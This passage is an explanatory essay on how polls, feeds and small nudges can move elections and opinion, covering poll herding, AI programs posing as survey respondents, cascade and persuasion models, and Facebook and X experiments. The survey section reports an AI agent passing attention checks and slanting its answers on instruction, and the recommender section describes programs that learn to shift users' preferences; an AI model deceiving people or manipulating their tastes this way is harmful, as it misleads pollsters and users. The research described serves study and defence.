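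The 2024 polls drew strong suspicion because they agreed so closely. In the battleground states, the typical spread of the candidates' margins was 2.3 points, compared with 3.3 in 2020 and 3.5 in 2016. Simple random samples of 1,000 voters in a tied race would have a spread of about 3 points, so the 2024 polls varied less than chance would predict.

AAPOR's task force compared each poll with the average of other firms' polls from the week before its release, and with the average from the week after. A firm that copies published results should be closer to the earlier polls, since it could not have seen the later ones. The task force found no such difference overall, and only one firm was significantly closer to the earlier polls.

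The task force attributed the agreement between polls to shared methods. Many firms now adjust their samples so that the respondents' votes in the previous election match the actual result. Most people vote for the same party in consecutive elections, so this removes much of the random variation between samples. When the task force applied one set of adjustments to the raw data from many firms, the spread of results shrank to about that of the firms' published polls.

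The test would have difficulty detecting copying in a race that barely moves, because the polls of the previous week and the following week look much alike. The reweighting exercise is stronger evidence, because it reproduces the agreement without any copying. It also means that the firms could all have been wrong together if voters had changed in a way that their last vote did not predict.

### The 2026 primaries

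Primaries are harder to poll than presidential elections because fewer people vote, party loyalty does not help them choose, and there are fewer good polls to average. The Philadelphia Inquirer reports that several Democratic campaigns in 2026 used unreliable polls to persuade supporters, donors and rivals that their candidates were surging.

Barnes, who had lost his Senate race in 2022, ran for governor of Wisconsin in 2026. Two weeks before the August primary he withdrew, saying it had become "very clear who our nominee is going to be". He meant Francesca Hong, who consistently led the polls by double digits. On the morning of the vote, Polymarket gave David Crowley a 3.6 per cent chance, but he narrowly beat Hong.

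A week earlier, in Michigan's Senate primary, the last eight public polls had put Abdul El-Sayed more than 10 points ahead of Haley Stevens, but he won by only one point. In Maine, Governor Janet Mills suspended her Senate campaign after poor polls dried up her donations, which left Graham Platner without serious opposition. Because she stopped campaigning before the primary, nobody can say whether those polls were right.

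None of this shows that anyone rigged the polls in Wisconsin or Michigan. Stevens blamed the industry's move from telephone interviews to online and text surveys, which are likely to reach too many young people for an electorate that skews older. Barnes's withdrawal may also explain part of the Wisconsin miss, because many of his supporters may have switched to Crowley.

Still, the episode shows how a poll can change an election without changing any voter's mind. Barnes's supporters lost their candidate because he believed the numbers, and each of them then chose freely among those who remained. Unless somebody produced those numbers to push him out, the poll influenced the election without anyone steering it. A campaign that wanted to push out a rival could try this deliberately, and Lis Smith, a Democratic strategist, predicts that every presidential candidate in 2028 will have a "cooked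 poll factory".

### AI respondents

Many pollsters now recruit from online panels, whose members answer surveys for small payments. The panels screen out careless people and simple bots with attention checks, such as an instruction to tick a particular box. *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research* (Westwood, 2025) tested whether an AI program could pass as a panel member. The program passed 99.8 per cent of 6,000 attention checks. When given tasks that few humans could do, such as reciting the American constitution, it usually declined to try.

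The program could also be told to slant its answers. When asked about the 2028 presidential election, it chose the Republican in 38 per cent of trials with no political instruction, 97 per cent after a single instruction to favour Republicans, and 1 per cent after one to favour Democrats. The mix of party affiliations it reported stayed much the same, so a pollster who checked the balance of the sample would not have noticed the slant.

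Westwood calculated that between 10 and 52 such respondents could have changed which candidate led in each of seven national polls from the last week of the 2024 campaign. The number is small because the race was close. In a poll of 1,600 people, a one-point lead is a difference of 16 respondents, so 17 extra supporters of the other candidate would overturn it. Seventeen dishonest humans would have the same effect, and a careful reader would not treat a one-point difference as a lead. Pushing the result beyond the margin of error would have taken 55 to 97 such respondents.

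Averaging polls gives only limited protection against fake respondents. Westwood simulated ten polls of 1,500 people and added fewer than 30 fake respondents to each of five polls. Thirty would shift each of those five by about 2 points and the average by about 1, enough to make a narrow lead look like a tie.

Critics object that passing a survey's checks is much easier than staying on a panel undetected. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, point out that the better panels track their members' devices and behaviour over time, and that Westwood never tested his program against those defences. One of them works for Prolific, a large panel company, and another used to advise it, but the objection is sound. Westwood acknowledges that fake respondents would need accounts and invitations, and that polls which contact people through random telephone numbers or postal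 addresses are probably immune.

Estimates of the number of AI survey respondents differ widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data* covers a study funded by Prolific that flagged fewer than 1 per cent of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but about 16 per cent of those from a thirteenth, Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The flagged answers were so poor that the researchers attributed them to old-fashioned bots. Westwood replied that nobody outside Prolific could check its detection tool.

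*Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* (Zhang, Walatka and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence, because the researchers first tried their tests on 211 people whom they watched take the survey in person. Only 2.4 per cent of them failed any of the five most effective tests, which included checks on typing rhythm and instructions in invisible text that only a program would read. All the ordinary commercial AI agents failed when they worked alone. On seven online platforms, the failure rate ranged from 6 per cent on Prolific to 41 per cent on Mechanical Turk, with the other five between 9 and 20 per cent.

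Some of those who failed may have been people who pasted in text or looked up answers. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot on Prolific in which 45 per cent of participants copied or pasted on a page with an open question. That suggests people were getting help with their answers, which is a different problem from a program answering in their place. The samples were also small, with 76 to 205 responses per platform.

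Most people who use a program to fill in surveys probably just want the payment, but they can bias a poll without meaning to. Westwood's program favoured the Democrat by 18 points when it had no political instructions. If a tenth of a poll's respondents were programs with the same bias and the humans were evenly split, the poll would show a Democratic lead of 1.8 points.

Zhang and colleagues also had an expert build an agent with full knowledge of their tests, and the tests never caught it. They were somewhat reassured that the agent cost $6.23 per completed survey, while each survey paid only $1. Tchernichovski and Jacoby (2026), in *From authenticity ecosystems to human–AI hybrid societies*, find this less reassuring because AI is quickly getting cheaper. Cost is an even weaker defence against someone who wants to sway a poll rather than earn the $1. At $6.23 each, 30 responses would cost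 less than $200, so the main obstacle would be getting 30 accounts accepted and invited.

### Do published polls change votes?

Bandwagon effects on votes are hard to measure, since whatever makes a candidate popular raises both their poll numbers and their vote share. Some people may also rally to the underdog, which would hide part of the effect.

Experiments avoid this problem by controlling what people see. Rothschild and Malhotra (2014), in *Are public opinion polls self-fulfilling prophecies?*, told participants that public support for certain policies was higher or lower, and found that participants were more likely to support a policy that seemed popular. Farjam (2021), in *The Bandwagon Effect in an Online Voting Experiment With Real Political Organizations*, found that showing people a poll before they voted gave the majority options about 7 per cent more of the votes. Both effects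 are probably larger than they would be in a national election, where people know more about the choices, care more and see many conflicting polls.

The best evidence from real elections comes from France. Voters in some overseas territories used to vote after exit polls had revealed the winner on the mainland, until a reform moved their voting a day earlier. *Exit polls, turnout, and bandwagon voting* (Morton, Muller and colleagues, 2015) estimated that knowing the result cut turnout by about 11 percentage points and made those who did vote more likely to choose the winner. Some of that second effect may have come from the loser's supporters staying at home. An exit poll that reveals the winner also influences voters much more than an ordinary poll a month before the vote.

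A large lead can also hurt the leader. In *Projecting Confidence*, Westwood, Messing and Lelkes (2020) found that forecasts expressed as a chance of winning made people more certain of the outcome and less likely to vote. A campaign that exaggerates its lead may therefore persuade some of its supporters that they needn't vote.

These effects are far too small for the pollster imagined earlier, who could pick the winner by publishing either 40 or 60 per cent and be right both times. That would require the actual vote to rise by 20 points when the published figure rose by 20 points. If the vote rose by only a twentieth of the exaggeration, a poll that overstated a candidate's share by 6 points would add 0.3 points to the candidate's actual share, enough to decide only a very close election.

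## How could small influences on individuals change a collective outcome?

An overstated poll might shift a candidate's share of the vote by a fraction of a point. Whether this matters depends on how individual choices combine. Small effects can add up, but they can also grow when people copy one another or when a program keeps adjusting what it shows them.

### Adding up votes

Suppose 10 million people vote in an election between two candidates. An optimiser reaches 20 per cent of them, and 1 per cent of those people switch sides. That is 20,000 votes. Each switch takes a vote from one candidate and gives it to the other, so the margin changes by 40,000 votes, or 0.4 percentage points:

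change in margin = 2 × share reached × share of those reached who switch = 2 × 0.20 × 0.01 = 0.004

This would decide only a very close contest. To overturn a 4-point lead with the same reach, the optimiser would have to change the votes of 10 per cent of the people it reached. Persuading a rival's supporters to stay at home has about half the effect of winning them over, because the favoured candidate does not gain their votes.

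Influence has more effect when seats are decided district by district. Suppose the same electorate lives in 100 equal districts and only ten of them are close. An optimiser that reached everyone in those ten would contact 1 million people instead of 2 million. At the same 1 per cent rate, it would move the margin there by 2 points, which might be enough to change who governs.

The voters who switch were probably almost undecided. Someone who slightly prefers one candidate already has reasons to vote for the other, so a small influence may be enough to change her vote, and she could honestly give those reasons as her own. The influence does not change the votes of the other 1.98 million people it reaches.

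This sum leaves out several features of real elections. Rival campaigns push in the opposite direction, an effect measured the day after an advertisement may be gone by election day, and voters talk to one another.

### Cascades

People often wait to see what others do before they act. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, modelled this by giving each person a threshold, the number or proportion of a group they must see acting before they join in. His main example was riots, but he meant the model to cover strikes, voting and the adoption of new technologies as well.

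Imagine 100 people in a square. Each has a threshold, the number of other people who must be rioting before they join in. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 now sees one rioter and joins, which makes two, so the person with threshold 2 joins as well. This continues until all 100 are rioting.

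If one person's threshold changes from 1 to 2, the first person still breaks a window, but the riot ends there because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. As Granovetter pointed out, a newspaper would probably describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens watching a troublemaker, although 99 of the 100 people are the same in both.

A false count could restart the riot by convincing the second crowd that two people were rioting. The two people with thresholds of 2 would then join, making three real rioters. The person with threshold 3 would follow, and soon all 100 would be rioting, each following their own threshold. An optimiser would need to inflate the count by only one, and only briefly, because the true count would then overtake the false one.

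The same model works for any mixture of thresholds. If *F*(*x*) is the share of people whose threshold is *x* or less, and *r* is the share now taking part, the share taking part at the next step is *F*(*r*). The process stops when *F*(*r*) = *r*. Granovetter tried a crowd of 100 whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation to about 12.2, the final number of rioters rose only to about six. Just above that value, the number jumped to nearly 100, although the average threshold was still 25.

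This sensitivity would also make real crowds hard to steer, because the optimiser would need to know the thresholds almost exactly. If crowds of 100 gather at random from a city whose residents have evenly spread thresholds, 37 per cent of them will contain nobody with a threshold of 0. Another 14 per cent will have one such person but nobody with a threshold of 1. So just over half of these crowds will have at most one rioter, for reasons that no planner could foresee.

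The basic model also assumes that everyone can see everyone else and gives each person's behaviour equal weight. When Granovetter simulated crowds in which friends counted for more than strangers, the chain of 100 usually broke. For most settings, the most common result was a single rioter.

Real people do not follow exact thresholds either. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) let each simulated person occasionally join too early or fail to join, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent. They drew the thresholds for groups of 100 from the bell curve at its tipping point. A quarter of the cascades reached nearly everyone when people followed their thresholds exactly, but virtually all did with the small errors, because somebody eventually joined early and closed the gap that would have stopped the cascade. Groups of ten remained unpredictable,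 but groups of 1,000 converged even faster than groups of 100.

If Macy and Evtushenko are right, removing one instigator is an unreliable way to stop a large crowd. They suggest that organisers of large groups should worry less about who starts and more about how keen people are on average. Changing the average takes more work than changing one person, so an optimiser may have less leverage over large cascades than Granovetter's example suggests.

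### Persuading someone who knows what you are doing

Steering can also be done openly. Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011), in *Bayesian Persuasion*, asked whether one person can change the decisions of another who reasons perfectly and knows about the attempt. In their example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible, while a judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence.

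With no evidence, she acquits everyone. If the prosecutor investigates so thoroughly that every case becomes certain, she convicts 30 per cent. But he can do better with a less thorough investigation. He chooses which tests to run and which questions to ask, and the law requires him to report whatever he finds. His best choice always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, and also does so for three in seven of the innocent. For 100 defendants, the results are:

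| | Evidence points to guilt | Evidence points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty (30) | 30 | 0 |
| Innocent (70) | 30 | 40 |

When the evidence points to guilt, the chance that the defendant is guilty is exactly 50 per cent, so the judge convicts. She convicts 60 per cent of defendants, although she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty and that the prosecutor designed the investigation to get convictions.

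He cannot change what she believes on average. In 60 per cent of cases she ends up 50 per cent sure of guilt, and in 40 per cent she ends up certain of innocence:

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.3

This average has to equal the 30 per cent she started with, whatever investigation he chooses. He gets the most convictions by making her just sure enough to convict in as many cases as possible, and certain of innocence in the rest. If she needs to be *q* sure of guilt to convict, he can get convictions in at most 0.3/*q* of cases. A judge who had to be 90 per cent sure would convict at most a third of defendants, barely more than the 30 per cent a thorough investigation would convict.

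The judge is right in 70 cases out of 100, the same as if she had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone. The investigation gave her real information, but the prosecutor designed it so that only he benefited.

If the prosecutor could hide how he designed the investigation, the limit would disappear. A judge who wrongly believed the investigation was thorough would convict whenever it pointed to guilt, so the prosecutor could choose one that always pointed to guilt. Campaigns that publish only their best polls depend on this kind of mistake, since a reader who knew how the campaign chose the polls would discount them.

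The theory assumes a great deal about both the prosecutor and the judge. The prosecutor must commit to reporting the result honestly, and Kamenica (2019) emphasises that the audience must understand how the information came about and respond to it rationally. The prosecutor also has to know the judge's beliefs and values. *Data-Driven Persuasion* (2025) studies a prosecutor who does not know what the judge believed beforehand. Robertson considers a judge who minds a wrongful conviction more than she values a just verdict, and finds that persuasion can still work, but only if the prosecutor does not underestimate how much she minds. If she had to be 60 per cent sure of guilt to convict and he aimed for 50, she would acquit everyone.

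In an election, a sender who can tell voters different things has more power than one who must tell them all the same thing. Suppose a committee of three must decide on a proposal that is good in 30 cases out of 100. It passes with two votes, and each member votes for it if she thinks it at least as likely to be good as bad. An adviser who speaks to all three together is in the prosecutor's position and can get it passed in 60 cases. If he writes to them privately, he can encourage all three in the 30 good cases and two members, chosen at random, in 45 of the 70 bad ones. Each member is then encouraged in 30 good cases and 30 bad ones, so she votes yes whenever she is encouraged, and the proposal passes in 75 cases.

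This works only if each member votes based on her own letter, without thinking about what the others know. If they compared letters, they would realise that a missing one meant a bad proposal. *Persuading Voters* (2019) analyses elections with a similar sender, who influences the result only by deciding which voters learn what. Private messages are also easier to plan than public ones. *Persuading Voters in District-based Elections* (2020) cites a proof that a computer can efficiently find a private scheme for elections that require a set number of votes, while even approximating the best public scheme is intractable in general.

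### Systems that change the people they learn from

The prosecutor acts once, but a feed algorithm acts every day and learns from the result. Its predictions are performative, meaning that they influence what they predict. If it predicts that a user will like a video and puts that video first, she is more likely to watch it. A prediction can also make itself wrong, as when a traffic service reports that a road is quiet and drivers fill it. Sometimes the whole purpose of a prediction is to influence the outcome. *When Predictions Shape Reality* gives the example of doctors predicting an illness in order to prevent it.

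Suppose a program guesses each evening whether a user wants news or sport. She wants sport on 60 per cent of evenings. At first it guesses at random and is wrong half the time. If it learns to guess sport every evening, its error falls to 40 per cent. But suppose that being shown sport every evening also changes her habits, until she wants it 90 per cent of the time. The error is now 10 per cent. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner divide a program's error after its release into two parts, which in this example are:

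final error = error on her old habits + change in error because her habits changed

0.10 = 0.40 + (0.10 − 0.40)

Learning reduced the error by 10 points, and the change in her habits reduced it by another 30. An engineer who looked only at the total would conclude that the program was excellent at prediction.

Companies routinely retrain their programs on recent data. Under certain mathematical conditions, repeated retraining settles at a stable point, where the program is the best available for the behaviour it has produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because the data collected there never contradict the program. The sport program would keep passing its tests, even if the user would have been happier with a mixture. One condition is that people's behaviour does not respond too strongly to changes in the program. Another is that the same program always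 produces the same behaviour, which is unrealistic if people grow bored or remember what they saw last year.

How much a company can gain in this way depends on how far it can move people. In *Performative Power*, Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022) measured this by how far a change to the company's program would move each person's behaviour from what it would otherwise have been, averaged over everyone. The company's performative power is the largest average that any change it could make would produce. Under fairly mild assumptions, this power limits how much the company can gain by steering people instead of just learning about them.

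A researcher can estimate a lower limit for a company's power over users' clicks without access to its internal systems. If swapping the first two search results would cut the share of users who click the originally top-ranked result from 30 to 18 per cent, the company's power over those clicks is at least 12 percentage points. Competition law already deals with companies using placement to influence users' choices. The European Union's General Court found that Google had favoured its own shopping service through more prominent placement, and American regulators accuse Amazon of steering shoppers away from offers outside its "Buy Box".

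In Hardt and colleagues' model, a monopoly has the most performative power, and the ability to personalise decisions increases it. Competition reduces it, and two companies offering perfect substitutes are enough to bring it to zero. But social networks are poor substitutes for one another, because a user who leaves one leaves her friends behind. The estimate from search results assumes that one person's clicks do not affect another's, which is reasonable for a search page over a short period but not for a hit song or a political movement.

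### Why it can pay to change what users want

A platform that earns money from engagement can show users more of what they like, or it can change its users. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) separates two kinds of change: the same people may come to want different things, or the platform may end up with different people. For example, an outlet that publishes inflammatory stories may attract readers with extreme views and drive moderates away, which improves its engagement scores although no reader's opinion has changed.

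The second version can increase engagement in the long run even if it reduces engagement at first. Suppose a user with varied tastes clicks on 6 posts a day when a program serves those tastes. If the program shows her only celebrity gossip, she clicks on 3 a day for ten days, develops a taste for gossip and then clicks on 9 a day.

| Total clicks | Serving her tastes | Changing her tastes |
|---|---|---|
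| After 10 days | 60 | 30 |
| After 100 days | 600 | 840 |

A program would serve the user's tastes if it were rewarded for the next ten days, but change them if it were rewarded for the next hundred. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) argue in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* that programs with long horizons have a direct incentive to shift people's preferences so that they are easier to satisfy. A program that tries many strategies and keeps the one with the highest reward may find this strategy without any programmer having thought of it.

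Rewarding a program only for short-term results removes its incentive to change users' tastes, but *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* points out that it may still change them incidentally. Giving it an incentive to keep tastes fixed would be worse in some ways, since tastes also change naturally. Carroll and colleagues suggest using past data to predict how a new program would shift preferences before its release, and treating some shifts as safe, such as those that would have happened without it.

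This argument is weakest in its assumption that tastes change easily. If the user in the example never came to like gossip, or left the site on the third day, the program would do best to serve the tastes she already had. Past data may also not show whether tastes changed, because someone who watches more gossip may have acquired a taste for it or discovered one she already had.

### Opinion as a control problem

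Engineers design controllers that bring a system to a chosen state, as a thermostat does with a room. Some now apply the same mathematics to opinions. Grünter, Johansson and Fontan (2026), in *On personal recommendations in social networks*, represent each opinion as a number from −1 to 1, and the recommender wants to bring everyone to 1. At each step, a person's new opinion is

*a* × (average opinion in her network) + (1 − *a*) × *u* × exp(−*α*(*u* − *x*)²)

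Here *x* is her present opinion, *u* is the position of the recommended content, and *a* is the weight she gives to other people. The exponential term makes content less persuasive the further it is from her opinion, and a larger *α* makes her reject distant content more readily.

Suppose *α* is 4 and everyone starts at 0.4. If the recommender sends everybody content at 0.5, opinion rises to 0.5. If it sends content at 0.9, opinion falls to about 0.05 because the content is too far from what people think.

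The recommender does better by treating people individually. When someone is at 0.4, it shows her content at about 0.61, and when she reaches 0.8, it shows her content at about 0.93. Grünter and colleagues proved that this policy always brings everyone to the target, wherever they start, and that no other policy gets there faster. The policy doesn't require data on who talks to whom. Each message is the one most likely to move that person at that moment, so an observer who saw only one person's feed might not notice that everyone was moving toward the same target.

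Both results depend on how the model treats rejection. When a person rejects content completely, the last term in the equation becomes zero, which pulls her opinion towards the neutral point. A real person who rejects a message may keep her opinion. The model therefore exaggerates the backfire. It also makes hostile people too easy to win over, because even a message they reject moves them from −1 towards 0.

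Its other assumptions also favour the recommender. The recommender has exact data on everyone's opinion, everybody is equally open to persuasion, and nobody is stubborn or hears from a rival recommender. Grünter and colleagues show that the recommender can work without an exact value for *α* if it assumes people are as hard to persuade as they might be, though it then takes longer. They simulated 20 people.

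Mariano and Frasca (2026), in *Pathological Regimes of Closed-Loop Recommendation Systems over Social Networks*, study a recommender that wants engagement but also pays penalties for polarising people or bombarding them with content. They treat engagement as agreement between a person's opinion and the content she sees, so people with strong opinions offer larger rewards. Ignoring some of their penalties, the system is sure to be well behaved if

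penalty on polarisation > (weight on engagement)² / (4 × penalty on strong recommendations)

Doubling the weight on engagement therefore requires four times the penalty on polarisation. If the penalty is too small, the policy that scores best on the company's own measure can let opinions grow more extreme without limit, and in some cases no best policy exists. Real opinions cannot become infinitely extreme, so the result is better read as a warning about instability than as a forecast. The model also assumes that the network never changes, and that the recommender knows the network and everyone's opinions and can recommend content of any strength, even if nobody has made it.

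Simulations show milder effects when nobody is steering users towards a particular opinion. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System and Users' Opinions*, simulated users who watch, like or dislike videos and a recommender that learns from their reactions. Populations that began neutral polarised more easily, while those that were already polarised did not become more so. Recommending videos with a wide range of positions hardly changed opinions. Promoting viral videos reduced polarisation, perhaps because users then saw more of the same videos. The simulated users never talked to each other, and influenced each other only through which videos became popular.

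Davidson and Ye also describe an earlier model by Perra and Rocha in which a program arranges each user's timeline. In the model, when opinions were evenly divided, almost none of the ordinary ways of arranging posts shifted the balance. But when the program deliberately inserted one position, opinion quickly moved towards it.

None of these models shows that a platform could steer the opinions of a real population. Experiments on real people are better evidence of how far opinions move, and simulations with AI agents raise further problems.

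### When users steer the algorithm

Users can be optimisers too. In *Can Users Fix Algorithms?*, Fedorova, Kitch and Podimata (2026) surveyed 100 users of recommendation platforms, and 32 said they had deliberately interacted with or avoided content to influence what other people saw. Readers on TikTok have also organised to boost books by marginalised authors, because they believe the algorithm suppresses them.

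Such campaigns can work because platforms often predict one person's tastes from those of similar people. A program with limited data learns the main patterns first and may miss a small group's tastes altogether, so it recommends bestsellers to readers who would prefer something obscure. If enough mainstream users also praise an obscure book, the program can detect the pattern and start recommending the book to the readers who would like it. Fedorova and colleagues proved that this can improve recommendations for some users without making them worse for anyone. The extra praise has to be strong enough for the program to detect, but not so strong that it treats the mainstream users as fans of obscure books.

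They also tested the idea on data from Goodreads, a site where people record what they read. They trained one recommender on real records and another on altered records, in which 80 per cent of the readers who mainly liked the 30 most popular books had each added one of ten niche titles. The second recommender served niche readers much better and was almost as accurate overall. But persuading 80 per cent of mainstream readers to join a campaign would be very difficult, and the campaigners would need to know which books niche readers wanted.

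The campaigners make their own likes a worse proxy for their tastes, yet the recommendations get better. The platform may also gain, because it can sell the extra engagement from the campaign to advertisers. Readers who are recommended the boosted books cannot tell that a campaign produced the recommendation. Someone with enough fake accounts could use the same method to promote a book that nobody wanted.

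## How far have real populations been moved?

A campaign to boost an obscure book relies on other people, or the programs that learn from them, responding to popularity the book has not earned. Sociologists have tested this with songs, and other researchers have changed what millions of people saw on social media, sometimes during elections. Some of these experiments had large effects and others had no detectable effect, depending mostly on what the researchers were trying to change.

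### Songs and comments

For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website called Music Lab, where 14,341 visitors could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download any they liked. Some visitors saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers divided the rest at random among eight "worlds" and also showed them how often earlier visitors in their own world had downloaded each song. The counts in every world started from zero. The researchers judged a song's quality by how well it did among visitors who saw no counts.

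In all eight worlds, the counts made popular songs more popular and unpopular ones less so, but different worlds had different hits, so success did not depend only on quality. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but the songs in between could finish almost anywhere. The gap between popular and unpopular songs and the differences between worlds both grew when the researchers listed the songs in order of popularity instead of scattering them across a grid.

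Nobody in this experiment was trying to promote a song. As with Granovetter's crowds, a small push at the start might have had a large effect, but a rival song could have received the same push by chance.

Salganik and Watts (2008) went further in *Leading the Herd Astray* and lied about which songs were popular. In a new experiment with 12,207 participants, they let a genuine ranking form and then inverted it for some visitors, so the least popular song appeared to be the most popular. For most songs the false popularity became real, because later visitors downloaded the songs that seemed to be doing well. But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the ranking as a whole did not stay inverted. Visitors also downloaded fewer songs in total, probably because the false ranking led them to try songs they didn't like. A company that promoted weak songs this way would therefore lose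 some business.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* describes how a better option can recover. The paper considers a population in which many people choose whatever is most popular but a substantial number choose what is best, which gives others a reason to do the same. Suppose there are two songs, and each group of visitors sees how the previous group split. A quarter of visitors always choose the better song, 15 per cent always choose the worse one, and the other 60 per cent choose each song in proportion to its popularity. If someone falsifies the figures so that the better song seems to have only 5 per cent of the downloads, the next group gives it 28 per cent:

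0.25 + 0.60 × 0.05 = 0.28

The group after that gives the better song 42 per cent, and its share eventually settles at 62.5 per cent, the same as it would have been without the false ranking. But if the 60 per cent all chose whichever song was ahead, the better song would stay at 25 per cent permanently. So a false ranking lasts longer when people choose whichever song is ahead than when they treat popularity as one clue among several.

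*Social influence bias* (Muchnik, Aral and Taylor, 2013) reports a five-month experiment on a working news site similar to Reddit. The researchers randomly planted false positive or negative votes on some of 101,281 comments and left the rest alone. According to MIT News, a planted positive vote made the next viewer 32 per cent more likely to vote for the comment. This is a relative increase, so if 50 viewers in 1,000 would have voted for the comment anyway, about 66 would with the planted vote. Comments given a positive vote ended with scores 25 per cent higher on average.

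Planted negative votes had no lasting effect on average. In their *Science* paper on social influence bias, Taylor and his colleagues (2013) explain that some readers added their own negative votes and others voted to correct the planted one, so the two responses cancelled out. They also checked whether planted positive votes had simply attracted more generous voters. They found little sign of this, but the same kinds of people did vote more favourably, so at least part of the effect was a change of opinion.

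Planted positive votes raised the scores of comments on politics, business, and culture and society, but not those on economics, IT or general news. Duncan Watts, one of the Music Lab researchers, asked whether the site's users were unusually positive, which would help explain why they corrected negative votes but not positive ones.

### Voting

On the day of the US congressional elections in November 2010, Facebook showed about 60 million adults a message encouraging them to vote. The message included a link to polling places, an "I Voted" button, and the faces of up to six friends who had already clicked the button. About 611,000 other users saw the message without the faces, and 613,000 saw no message. Bond, Fariss and colleagues (2012), in *A 61-million-person experiment in social influence and political mobilization*, then checked public records to see which of 6.3 million of these users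 had voted.

The message with faces raised turnout by 0.39 percentage points. The message without them had no effect, so people seem to have responded to their friends rather than to the reminder. The estimate is imprecise despite the experiment's enormous size, because only 1 per cent of users were in the group that saw no message. The true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.06 to 0.72 points.

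People were also more likely to vote if their close friends had received the message. Bond and colleagues estimated that it brought out about 60,000 voters directly and another 280,000 through friends, together 0.14 per cent of the voting-age population. The second figure is less certain, because the effect per friend was only just outside the range expected by chance.

Facebook repeated the experiment in the 2012 presidential election. Jones, Bond and colleagues (2017), in *Social influence and political mobilization*, matched 15 million users to voting records and found that turnout was 0.17 points higher among those assigned to the messages, but this difference could have been chance. When they adjusted for whether each person had voted in 2010, the estimate rose to 0.24 points and was statistically significant. They calculated that the messages produced about 270,000 extra votes, two-thirds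 of them through friends. A smaller effect is unsurprising in a presidential election, when most people who can be persuaded to vote have already heard from the campaigns.

These messages were open and did not favour a party. But a platform could show such a message only to people likely to support one candidate, and none of them could tell from their own screens who else had received it. In 2000 George W. Bush won Florida, and with it the presidency, by 537 votes. If a message raised turnout by 0.39 points, showing it to about 138,000 of Al Gore's supporters would have produced enough votes to cancel that lead. If the true effect is only 0.06 points, it would have had to reach about 900,000 of them.

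Laboratory studies suggest larger effects. *The Platform Messaging Effect (PME)* (2026) reports that repeated reminders on a social media platform could raise people's intentions to vote by 14.9 per cent, and estimates that this could add 2 to 3 million voters in an American national election. The reminders used social pressure, and the participants had fewer distractions than they would at home. Intentions are also easier to change than behaviour. In the 2010 experiment, showing friends' faces raised the share of users who clicked "I Voted" by 2.08 percentage points, about five times its effect on actual voting.

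### Mood

For one week in January 2012, Facebook altered the feeds of 689,003 people without asking them (Kramer, Guillory and Hancock, 2014, *Experimental evidence of massive-scale emotional contagion through social networks*). For some users, it hid a proportion of friends' posts that contained a positive word, and for others, a proportion of those that contained a negative word. The proportion ranged from 10 to 90 per cent, and comparison groups lost a similar number of posts chosen at random.

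When Facebook hid positive posts, the share of positive words in people's own posts fell by 0.1 percentage points, or about one positive word in every 25 posts of average length (about 40 words). Hiding negative posts reduced negative words by a similarly small amount. No effect on word choice exceeded 0.02 standard deviations. People also wrote about 3 per cent fewer words when Facebook hid positive posts, a larger effect than the change in how positive their posts were.

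Even these small effects may not be changes in mood. A program counted positive and negative words in people's posts, and people can match the tone of their friends' posts without feeling any different. Kramer and colleagues argue that copying cannot be the whole explanation, because people who saw fewer positive posts also used slightly more negative words, but that increase was even smaller.

The study became notorious for its secrecy. In *Editorial Expression of Concern and Correction*, the journal's editor, Verma, wrote that Facebook might not have followed the principles of informed consent, although as a private company it did not have to follow the journal's rules.

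### Why the Meta and X experiments disagree

During the 2020 American election, academics worked with Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, to test larger changes in a series of experiments. Guess and colleagues (2023) switched thousands of consenting users from the usual feed algorithm to a chronological feed for three months. These users spent less time on the platforms and saw a substantially different mix of political content, but their political attitudes did not detectably change. Other experiments in the series removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. These also found no effect on political attitudes, as Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) note in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*.

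All these experiments took something away from people who had already used the algorithm for years, so they don't establish that feed algorithms have no influence on political opinion. Gauthier and colleagues tested both switching the algorithm off and switching it on, on X in the summer of 2023. They paid 4,965 active American users to spend seven weeks on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random. About a quarter had previously chosen the chronological feed, so the experiment switched the algorithm on for some of them.

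Switching on the algorithm made people's views more conservative by 0.12 standard deviations, on an index covering policy priorities and current events. If one person using the algorithm and one not using it were picked at random, the user would have the more conservative score about 53 times in 100, compared with 50 if the algorithm had no effect. People who switched were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Their party loyalties did not change, and neither did their affective polarization, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and towards the opposing one.

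Switching the algorithm off had no detectable effect on any of these opinions. A small sample doesn't explain this, since that part of the experiment had three times as many participants.

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people followed. At the time, X's algorithm showed users more posts by conservatives and political activists than the chronological feed did, and users who switched to the algorithm found and followed some of these accounts. A chronological feed shows posts from every account a user follows, so these accounts would still appear there if the user later switched the algorithm off. Among the small group who let the researchers record their feeds, switching the algorithm on raised conservative accounts' share of posts in the chronological feed by 9 percentage points, or 60 per cent.

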